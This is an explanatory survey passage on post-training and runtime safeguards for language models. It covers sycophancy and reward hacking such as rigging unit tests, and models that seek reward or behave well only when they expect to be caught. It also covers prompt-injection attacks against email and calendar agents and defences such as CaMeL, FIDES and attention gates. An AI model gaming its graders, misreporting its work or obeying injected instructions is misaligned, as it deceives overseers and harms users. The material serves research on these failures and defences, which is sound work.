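If $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term causes no damage. But the loss surface is curved, so the second term can bend the path towards those directions. Movement along them then grows as $t^2$. Damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as $t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

This fourth-power law describes a relatively mild case. If the new task pushes into the sensitive directions from the start, damage grows as $t^2$, which is larger than $t^4$ early in training. Springer and colleagues call the decline inevitable, but it follows only if $Hg$ points partly into the sensitive directions. They did not measure this because it would take too much compute. The derivation also assumes the model starts at an optimum for safety, and it covers only the beginning of training.

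They did confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. A simpler measure, the overlap between the weight changes and those directions, mostly separated more damaging datasets from less damaging ones when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. The argument isn't specific to RLHF, or even to safety, so any skill that depends on a few sensitive directions could suffer in the same way.

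### Whether lost safety means a return to pretraining

A model can become less safe without becoming more like its base model. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on different selections from Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions, to see whether the models became more like their base models. One selection contained the 20% of examples with the largest gradients, and another contained the 20% with gradients closest to the median size.

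Training on the large-gradient examples raised Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of unsafe answers from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for the median examples. It also left the model closer to its pretrained distribution than the median examples did (a KL divergence of 0.14 instead of 0.18) and further from the original chat model (0.25 instead of 0.17). Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, but even after training on the large-gradient examples, it was much closer to the chat model (0.14) than to the pretrained one (0.51).

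This partly supports elasticity. Bach and colleagues note that many large-gradient examples ask for very short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style. Some of the movement towards the pretrained model may therefore be a change of format. They also found that in parts of the last layer, the gradients of these examples pointed back towards the pretrained weights slightly more than those of other examples, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, but they found no such effect in the middle layers.

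### What easy reversal proves

By the baseline set out earlier, quick relearning suggests suppression only if a comparable model that never had the behaviour would learn it more slowly. Otherwise, the relapse shows only that the behaviour is easy to teach. None of these studies included such a model, and one would be hard to make because web text contains examples of almost every behaviour. Huang and colleagues came closest by comparing models with the same current behaviour but different histories, though they studied a behaviour learned in fine-tuning, not pretraining.

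Guo and colleagues found better evidence when models relapsed after harmless training. This suggests that safety training had only suppressed a tendency to comply with harmful requests. But the harmless data, Alpaca, consists of examples in which an assistant does what a user asks, so it may have taught the models to comply in general. Training on plain text without any requests would be a cleaner test.

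Refusals may be more fragile than other things learned late in training, but results from two models don't settle the matter. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 7B about a set of news articles, which raised its score on questions about them from 32.1 to 39.4. It still scored 37.9 after further training on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.6 to 46.2 and then fell to 39.8, below its starting score.

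The refusals were also easy to bring back. Guo and colleagues found that after the 100-example training, ten safety examples returned the rate of unsafe answers to zero. By the critics' reasoning, the harmless training would have only suppressed the refusals, just as safety training had only suppressed compliance. Easy reversal is good evidence that a model can still produce both behaviours and that a little training can switch between them, but it gives no reason to treat the older behaviour as the model's true one.

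## Replacing human preferences with rewards that can be checked

Some unwanted behaviours persist because preference training rewards them. If raters like being agreed with, a model that agrees with them scores well. Verifiable rewards address this by having a program check each response, so raters' preferences don't affect the score. They work well on tasks with clear checks, but models also learn to pass the checks in ways their developers didn't intend.

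### What raters reward

A sycophantic model may give in to a user's mistaken objection or flatter the user by praising a weak poem. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants. They also found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Some kinds of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning, but the model they studied was already sycophantic beforehand, so earlier training must have contributed.

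The 2026 experiments described earlier suggest that most sycophancy appears after pretraining, though not always at the same stage. In OLMo 3, DPO raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 12% to 32%.

Preference training can produce a rise of that size from a very slight bias. By the reweighting formula, with $\beta$ at 0.1, sycophantic responses would need to score only about 0.12 points higher than others to go from 12% to 32%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is the advantage they would have if raters chose them 53% of the time. A developer reading through the comparisons would hardly notice. (OLMo 3's pairs came from models, not human raters, so this illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't explain that experiment.)

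### What a ranking leaves out

More careful raters could remove such a bias. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that comparisons would still be inadequate, because they record which response is better but not by how much.

To illustrate their argument, suppose a model faces three problems that it can't tell apart, so it has to use the same strategy on all of them. The table gives the value of the answer each strategy would produce.

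| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Check every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Work backwards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. On each problem, the best strategy gets two ranking points, the second best gets one and the worst gets none. Answering directly wins by four points to three, although checking every step is worth more overall.

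No algorithm can reliably find the best strategy from rankings alone. If checking every step were worth only 0.1 on each problem, the rankings would stay the same, but the total value of checking would be 0.3 and answering directly would be the best choice. The algorithm's input is the same in both cases, so whichever strategy it picks will be wrong in one of them.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of $m$ strategies, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which query. For any such model, and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is a set of values for which

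$$\frac{\text{value of the best model that training could reach}}{\text{value of the model that training produces}} \;\ge\; c\sqrt{m},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The result holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. It assumes that there are far more possible queries than strategies or internal representations.

The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't establish how often real tasks resemble it. Disagreement between raters can supply some of the missing information. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer the direct answer to problem 1 over the checked one 52% of the time if the checked one were worth 0.9, and 71% of the time if it were worth 0.1. An algorithm could work out the difference in value from enough comparisons. Zhao and colleagues reply that real disagreement may not follow this formula, and they prove that comparisons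 can still fail under a different version of it. They also point to a remedy. A small number of numerical scores, growing only with the square of $\log m$, is enough to keep the loss below a constant factor.

They suspect that rankings do the most harm to reasoning, where a careful strategy may rarely be the best one for any single problem. For each of 50 questions, they paired two correct answers, only one of which backtracked, or went back over earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. That preference is sensible when both answers are correct, but training on many such choices would discourage a habit that helps on harder problems.

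### From prompt to update

In training with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores each one, and the optimiser makes the higher-scoring responses more probable.

A prompt might ask for an explanation of the tides in at most 50 words, formatted as a JSON object (a standard data format) with the fields "answer" and "source". The checker parses the response, looks for the two fields and counts the words. It gives a reward of 1 if the response meets all the requirements and 0 otherwise.

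A common update rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with the others in its group. As Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) set out in *G3PO*, response $i$ in a group of $G$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} ,$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. If two of eight responses pass, each of them gets an advantage of 1.62, and each of the other six gets −0.54.

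If all eight attempts in a group pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of its groups contain a failure. The pressure to remove a fault therefore weakens as the fault becomes rarer, as it does in preference training.

The checker in this example also ignores the tides. A JSON object with two empty fields would earn full marks.

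Developers can write a similar check for sycophantic agreement. They can ask the model a question with a known answer, have a simulated user object to its reply, and reward the model if its final answer is correct. In some conversations the user has to be right and the model's first answer wrong, or the training will reward the model for never changing its answer. But no simple program can check whether praise for a poem is honest.

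### Instruction-following in a corporate system

In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) compared preference training with verifiable rewards while building a model for more than 200 applications inside one company. Their annotators had reviewed 2,500 responses and traced 37.9% of failures to ignored instructions or wrong formatting. A program can check many such instructions, so the team expanded 54 handwritten rules into about 43,000, each with code to test whether a response followed it.

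DPO on this data did not improve instruction-following and made responses about 1.5 times as long. On a Russian version of IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, an 8-billion-parameter model followed 76.5% of instructions after supervised fine-tuning and 75.0% after DPO. Reinforcement learning with the team's final reward raised this to 80.2%. But the original model, Qwen3-8B, had scored 78.6%, so more than half of the gain only recovered what supervised fine-tuning had lost.

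The first version of the reward used the checks alone. The score rose quickly, but the responses became much shorter and less useful. In one example, the developer told the model to write its answer as an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE" with the first letters of the lines. The user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans does. The model wrote only the seven letters, one to a line, which followed the developer's instruction but did not give the answer, 50.

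Tsymboi and colleagues fixed this by bringing back a reward model. If $V$ is the score from the checks and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha,\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha,\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\alpha$ is the average score of eight answers that a much larger model gave to the same prompt. If passing the checks earns 1 point, a good response that passes now gets 2, an empty one that passes gets 0.5, and one that fails gets 0. Combining checks with learned preferences gave the best results.

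Each reward mainly improved what it measured. In the 32-billion-parameter version, training on checkable instructions raised the IFEval score from 0.787 to 0.827 but lowered the score on the company's ordinary requests from 66.0 to 64.3. Training with a reward model raised the ordinary-request score to 70.7, while the IFEval score fell to 0.773. The team trained separate models for different skills and then merged their weights.

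### Passing the check without doing the task

The acrostic is an example of reward hacking, which Tsymboi and colleagues found with every reward they tried. When a reward depended on matching the correct tool use exactly, the model learned to call a tool whenever it was uncertain. When the reward came from a reward model that favoured long answers, the model began to write extra questions of its own and answer them. Models can therefore game learned preferences too, but a check can be easier to fix because a developer can read its code and see what it leaves out.

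A flawed check can also reward the wrong kind of reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes puzzles in which a model has to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards stopped looking for rules and instead listed each train's direction, which satisfied the checker. A checker that applied the model's answer to new trains would have caught this. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* also found that training raised scores on two problems, one about scheduling and one about sequences, but often by reinforcing superficial shortcuts.

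Checking the final answer also leaves the written reasoning unsupervised. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured how much the reasoning affected the answer, and whether a reader could reach a clear answer from the reasoning alone. Training on outcomes made Qwen2.5 models more accurate but did not reliably improve either measure. Adding rewards for both measures improved them without reducing accuracy, so developers can partly fix this problem.

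### Combining checks with other signals

The simplest way to combine a check with a preference score is to add them, but then a well-written wrong answer can outscore a clumsy right one. Pronesti and colleagues avoid this by ranking responses by correctness first and using the preference score only to break ties. The score comes from a process reward model, which judges each step of the working. In a group of six with three correct responses, the advantages run from 2 down to −2 at equal intervals, and the wrong answer with the highest preference score gets −0.4.

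On seven mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.1% with this method, 37.4% with checks alone and 39.5% with the best weighted sum. The mathematics results come from a single training run per method. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the average score from the process reward model rose from 0.64 to 0.77 while accuracy dipped from 78.1% to 77.6%, so the model was still learning to raise its score without getting more answers right. With an unweighted sum, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. Putting correctness first therefore limits the damage from gaming, but it relies entirely on the checker, because a high preference score cannot make up for a right answer being rejected.

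Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use demonstrations in place of preference scores. Their method, VARL, trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the first model's output. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{the response passes the check}] \times D,$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. A response that fails earns nothing, and one that passes earns more if it looks like something a person would have written. When fixing bugs, models trained only on unit tests tended to rewrite whole programs, even though the prompt told them not to. With VARL, the share of bugs fixed rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones.

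They also tested VARL on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by altering the file that tested its answer. About 10% of the demonstrations contained this cheat. Ordinary training with verifiable rewards led to cheating more than 96% of the time, while VARL kept it to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Midway through training, cheating rose briefly, then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. The method relies on most of the demonstrations being honest.

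Damani and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not prevent the cheating at any strength β they tried. They attribute this to the penalty working token by token, so that a cheating response can look much like an honest one. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too small. Even if the model had cheated only 1% of the time at first, always cheating would add only about $4.6\beta$ to the penalty. At the largest $\beta$ they tested, 0.01, that is less than 0.05 points, while passing the test earned a full point.

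*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) uses checks to correct responses as well as score them. A developer writes a requirement as a program, such as "the number sent to the calculator must equal the computed value". If a response sends 7.1 when the value is 7.095, the software corrects the response, checks it again and adds the corrected version to the data for supervised fine-tuning. In three areas (arithmetic, code safety and citations), models broke the rules in 13.1% of cases after DPO on human judgements and 2.5% after CAPE.

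Most of that improvement may come from the checks rather than from abandoning preference training. Ball also ran DPO on pairs built from the programs' results, and the violation rate fell to 5.8%. CAPE achieved 5.6% when an open model parsed the responses, and reached 2.5% only with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Someone else needs to repeat the work, both because Ball was testing his own method and because he names the base model as Llama-4-8B-Instruct, although the Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025 were all much larger.

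Ball argues that many requirements that seem subjective become checkable once the context is fixed. Five annotators agreed only moderately on whether a response was good medical advice (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more (0.73) on whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged the risks. Agreement reached 0.98 when they ran a program and reported its result, which is unsurprising because they were all reading the same program's output.

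### Reweighting and new abilities

Training on a verifiable reward with a KL penalty has the same kind of exact solution as RLHF, a reweighting of the starting model. It can suppress only the faults that the check detects. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 10% of attempts, cheats the tests in 1% and fails in the other 89%. With a small enough $\beta$, training almost eliminates the failures. But honest solutions and cheats receive the same reward, so their ratio stays at ten to one and the rate of cheating rises to about 9%.

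Researchers disagree about whether such training can also give a model new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues argued that the training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when $k$ was large.

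Two invented problems illustrate how this can happen:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average, one attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 61% |

Training has made the model much better at problem A and worse at problem B. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both, but the trained model usually fails on B.

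Pronesti and colleagues cite a reply by Wen and colleagues, who consider the result an artefact of the measure. A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the trained models showed gains on a measure that included the reasoning. However, some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness, which suggests that training brought out an ability they already had. Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards.

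*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) provides evidence that training can produce behaviour that prompting can't elicit. Models trained with verifiable rewards sometimes write their reasoning in seemingly nonsensical language. In Koller's experiments, this drift arose on new reasoning tasks, where nobody could elicit the desired behaviour from the base model. Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. The training that adds most to a model's abilities may therefore also make its reasoning harder to monitor.

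The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. If a solution takes 40 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Training on shorter problems could raise its reliability to 98% per step, which would let it succeed about 45% of the time. One could call this a reweighting, since the model could already produce every step, but for its users it is a new ability.

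Whether training removes old behaviours matters more to the critics' thesis than whether it adds new abilities. A model can learn to solve harder problems and still flatter its users, because a reward for correct solutions does not penalise flattery.

### Reward-seeking

A model trained with checkable rewards may also learn to reason about the grader. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as forming beliefs about the grader and acting on what the grader seems to reward. A model might do this because it values the grader's approval, or because high scores protect some other goal, for instance by keeping developers from modifying the model.

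Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A simple game-playing program can exploit a flaw in its scoring without any concept of a reward. Conversely, a language model might consider rigging its unit tests, conclude that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the task properly. It would behave well for as long as it expected cheating to be caught. By the definition used here, training would have suppressed the cheating without removing it, and a test of the model's answers alone would miss this.

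Graders and users usually want the same thing, so a model's ordinary behaviour seldom reveals which of them it is trying to please. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had included no safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and its users or developers liked another, then measured which preference it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more.

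*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear, which suggests that training with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The result doesn't overturn the original finding, because it comes from one person's project on a training course, and Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including how they were trained.

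The same stage of training did affect how often Olmo 3 mentioned that it might be taking a test. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, such remarks became more common with supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply with DPO and increased again with verifiable rewards. In the 32-billion-parameter model, about three more weeks of that stage roughly doubled their frequency. Noticing a test differs from seeking reward, but these remarks are associated with inflated safety scores, so developers could overestimate how much the training has improved the model.

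Reward-seeking also complicates the advice to train on more varied tasks, because trying to please the grader earns reward in all of them, as in the toy model described earlier. Developers who add more kinds of checkable task therefore also need to test what the model does when it believes nobody is grading it.

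## Enforcing constraints outside the model's weights

Using a check as a training reward changes what a model tends to do. A developer can also impose a hard constraint by running a check while the model is in use and blocking every output that fails. For example, if a program removes a forbidden token before the sampling rule picks one, that token's probability is exactly zero, however high it was before. Similarly, a program that blocks email to addresses outside a company stops every such email from the model, whether the model wrote it by mistake, on a stranger's instructions, or because its input contained signs that nobody was grading it.

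A hard constraint stops a behaviour from having an effect for as long as someone keeps the program that enforces it running. The weights stay the same, so the constraint neither suppresses nor removes the behaviour in the sense used here. The guarantee also covers only what the program controls, so an agent that can't email an outsider may still be able to post the same text on a public web page.

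### Checking each token

Constrained decoding applies a rule while the model writes. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a method in which a developer supplies a formal grammar, such as the rules of JSON. After each token, a parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that the grammar allows next. The software masks every other token by setting its probability to zero. It then divides the probability of each allowed token by their total, $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to one.

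A grammar can restrict an answer's content as well as its layout. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the task of joining the last letters of four names. Each model reasoned freely, then a larger model extracted the answer, with or without a rule allowing only four-letter answers. On the same reasoning, the rule raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Rules about content, such as the number of letters, helped more consistently than rules about format alone, with gains of up to 17.4%.

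Several earlier studies found that constrained decoding makes models reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of that loss to differences in the prompt and the requested format, such as asking a model to reason inside a JSON field instead of in ordinary prose. When they kept both the same, the constrained versions did at least as well. Constraining the reasoning itself gave less consistent results. Forcing responses to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

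They also prove that, for fixed reasoning, masking can't reduce the probability of the right answer, provided the constraint allows that answer. Masking divides the answer's probability by $Z$ at each step, and $Z$ is never more than one. The proviso is important because a form that accepts only whole numbers rules out the answer 2.5, and one that requires a date of birth and has no "unknown" option forces the model to guess.

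### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can still change which valid output a model is likely to produce. Suppose a model starts a database query with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all of its continuations after B are.

Since both openings can lead to a valid query, the software allows both. The model chooses A 90% of the time, and masking then steers it into one of the few valid continuations. The alternative is to condition on validity, which means keeping the model's own distribution over complete queries and discarding the invalid ones. Valid queries that start with A have a probability of $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, and those that start with B have a probability of 0.1. The share that starts with A is therefore

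$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.1} \approx 8.3\%.$$

| Output | No constraint | Masking | Conditioning on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid query starting with A | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Valid query starting with B | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Invalid query | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

Masking makes neither kind of valid query less likely, as the proof requires. But it makes valid A queries 100 times as likely and leaves the probability of valid B queries unchanged, so it favours the opening that would usually have led the model to an invalid query. If the right query starts with B, masking produces it at most 10% of the time, even though conditioning would choose B more than 90% of the time. If the right query starts with A, masking does better than conditioning. The proof therefore shows only that masking is no worse than letting the model produce invalid text and counting that as a failure, not that it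 is the best way to enforce a rule.

The exact correction is simple to write down. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the conditional probability of a next token $v$ after the text $y$ as

$$p(v\mid y,\text{valid}) = p(v\mid y)\,\frac{h(yv)}{h(y)},$$

where $h$ is the probability that the model, continuing without any constraint, would end up with valid text. In the example, $h$ is 0.01 after A, 1 after B and 0.109 at the start. For a real grammar, computing $h$ would mean adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations.

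A developer can avoid the calculation by generating complete queries until one is valid. This takes about nine attempts on average in the example, but could take thousands with a stricter grammar. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model to estimate $h$ from the parser's current state and the candidate token, using 1,000 sample outputs for each grammar. On database queries and logical formulas, their method's output distribution was on average four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's, measured by KL divergence. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while a method based on repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

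The distortion is small when the model already tends to follow the rule. Each step adds $-\ln Z$ to the divergence from the unconstrained model, where $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this a "projection tax". A step adds 0.01 if $Z$ is 99%, but 4.6 if $Z$ is 1%. Training a model to use a format and then enforcing it is therefore better than relying on enforcement alone.

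### One email task

The most useful constraints on an agent usually apply to its actions rather than its tokens. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that a user asks to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". An ordinary agent reads the calendar, adds the entries to its context and decides what to do next. If a stranger has sent an invitation with instructions in its description, the agent may follow them, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

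CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes the decisions before the agent reads any outside text. It uses two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program, and a quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. For this task the program has three steps:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Have the quarantined model format the entries.
3. Email the result to john.doe@company.com.

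Ordinary software runs the program and passes the calendar text along as a variable. The privileged model, which chose the steps and the address, never reads that text, so the invitation can't add a fourth step or change the address, however persuasive its wording. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity.

Controlling the program's steps doesn't prevent the invitation from affecting what the email contains. The invitation could cause the quarantined model to leave out a meeting or invent one, and John would then receive a false schedule from a trusted colleague.

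### Labels and policies

Rules about where information may go can limit this second kind of damage. CaMeL includes such rules, and so does FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). FIDES labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. When a program combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. One rule allows an email only if every recipient may read everything in it.

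Suppose John is allowed to see the user's work meetings, but today's calendar also includes a medical appointment that only the user and a doctor are allowed to see. Only the user is allowed to see the combined schedule, so the software blocks the email to John. The user may want this, or may have already told John about the appointment. The software blocks the email in both cases unless someone changes the label.

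Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the test of tool-using assistants mentioned earlier, with GPT-4o as the model. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks. With the checks on, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any. The table gives the percentage of legitimate tasks each completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
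|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the lost usefulness by hiding untrusted text in variables, so that reading one email doesn't make every later action suspect. Stronger models use the variables better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many of the banking failures were unavoidable, because the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. A system that never lets outside text choose its actions can't do that, even when the file is a genuine bill.

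The guarantee also covers only direct transfers of information, not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices, and the attack results don't show this limit. If an agent orders a taxi only on days with a hospital appointment, the taxi company learns something about the user's health. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would prevent this, but it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something private.

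Tests of CaMeL show a similar trade-off. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on, about half as many as a rival design. Both papers were promoting alternatives to CaMeL and had to adapt or configure it for their tests, so these figures may underestimate what a careful developer could achieve. CaMeL also needs a description of the format of a tool's output because, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, the privileged model has to write code that handles the output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output first.

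### Letting a little information through

Suppose John replies with some times when he could meet, and the assistant has to book one. The assistant needs some information from his email to choose an action, but passing the whole message to the privileged model would expose that model to untrusted text, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send the privileged model only numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list written in advance. The quarantined model reads John's email and returns a short list of time slots, such as "Friday 15:00", each from a fixed set. Constrained decoding enforces the format. The privileged model compares the slots with the user's calendar and either books one or proposes others. If the email asks for the user's private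 appointments, that request cannot reach the privileged model, which can read them.

In simulated exchanges between 100 pairs of people, an unprotected GPT-4o agent scheduled 90% of meetings successfully but leaked private calendar details in 63% of the exchanges when the other party tried to extract them. The protected agent scheduled 91% and leaked nothing. A shopping agent did equally well under the same approach. It received each customer review only as two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for the review's relevance.

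The protection reduced performance much more when the task was fixing software bugs. The protected agent received file numbers, line numbers and categories such as "off-by-one bug" instead of the original report. The share of bugs that GPT-5.2 fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, while the success rate of injected instructions fell from 98.9% to zero. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop in fixed bugs to how much information a bug report conveys in ordinary language. A line number leaves out why a user thinks the program is wrong, whereas a time slot captures nearly everything that matters about John's availability.

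The restriction blocks commands but not lies. John could offer a time when he doesn't intend to turn up, and a dishonest review could still earn a high score. The types also need tight limits. A long enough list of numbers could encode a sentence, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists.

### When the agent has to look at a screen

All these designs work best with tools whose effects are clear from the call itself. Software can check the recipient of an email, but the effect of clicking a point on a screen depends on what is there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model never sees the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches,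 compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An outsider still can't add steps to the plan, but a misleading page can cause the quarantined model to misread the screen and so send the agent down the wrong branch of the plan. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defence against this will be probabilistic, because a rule about clicks can't refer to what a click means.

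### Separation inside the model

Some researchers try to get the benefits of separation while keeping a single, flexible model. ASIDE, an architecture by Zverev and colleagues, rotates the vector of every token that comes from untrusted text. The word "write" then has one vector in an instruction and another on a web page, which removes the overlap between single tokens described earlier.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, change the attention operation instead. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which decides how much to draw on every earlier token. The researchers give each head a set of gates between 0 and 1 that reduce its attention to text from a given source. If $s_j$ is the head's usual score for token $j$, and $\sigma(g_j)$ the gate for that token's source, the new attention weight is

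$$a_j = \frac{\sigma(g_j)\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_i \sigma(g_i)\,e^{s_i}}.$$

Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between a user's request and an instruction on a web page. With a gate of 1 for the user and 0.1 for the page, the request gets 91% of the attention and the page 9%. Other heads can keep their gates open to the page, so the model can still summarise it. For Llama 3.3 70B, training sets only 46,080 gate values and leaves the original weights unchanged.

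Shilov and colleagues compared the gates with SecAlign, the preference-training method behind Meta-SecAlign, by training attacking models against each version. The highest attack success rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 97% with no defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. The gates also preserved the models' ordinary abilities better. ASIDE completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks in these tests because it often failed to produce usable tool calls, although its training data contained only simple, single-turn requests.

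These are large improvements, and the gated models need no separate planner or list of policies. But they come with no guarantee. Ordinary software can label the source of each token exactly, but how the network uses the label depends on training. A gate never reaches zero, and if every head blocked untrusted text completely, the model couldn't process it at all. Attackers with full access to the gated GPT-OSS-20B still reached a 50% success rate, though they needed about three times as much computing power as against the original.

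CaMeL's guarantee holds because the privileged model can't follow an instruction that the software never shows it. The guarantee would still hold if someone replaced the model with a worse one.

### Accepting only checked work

A hard constraint can also apply to finished work. For example, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results under fixed rules. The model that wrote the proof may guess at steps, state them with unwarranted confidence or imitate the style of a textbook, but none of this affects whether the checker accepts the proof.

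A proof checker lets people use work they couldn't realistically check themselves. If a team of AI agents writes a formal proof that would fill thousands of pages, readers don't have to know how often the agents made mistakes, because the checker rejects any proof that contains one.

People who use a proof checker still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions. If the definition of a prime number mistakenly includes 1, the checker will still accept a valid proof, but of the wrong theorem. Checking that the statement and definitions are the intended ones takes far less work than reading the proof, but a proof checker can't do it, because the intended meaning exists only in mathematicians' heads and informal writing.

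Software tests provide a weaker guarantee, since they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. The difference matters most when a model can retry many times. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task correctly in 0.1% of attempts, and in 1% of attempts writes a faulty program that passes every test. A system that retries until the tests pass will deliver a faulty program ten times out of eleven. A sound proof checker rejects every false proof, so the only downside of retrying is the extra time and money. Developers can prove that a program meets a specification instead of testing it, but then they have to write a specification that captures everything they want.

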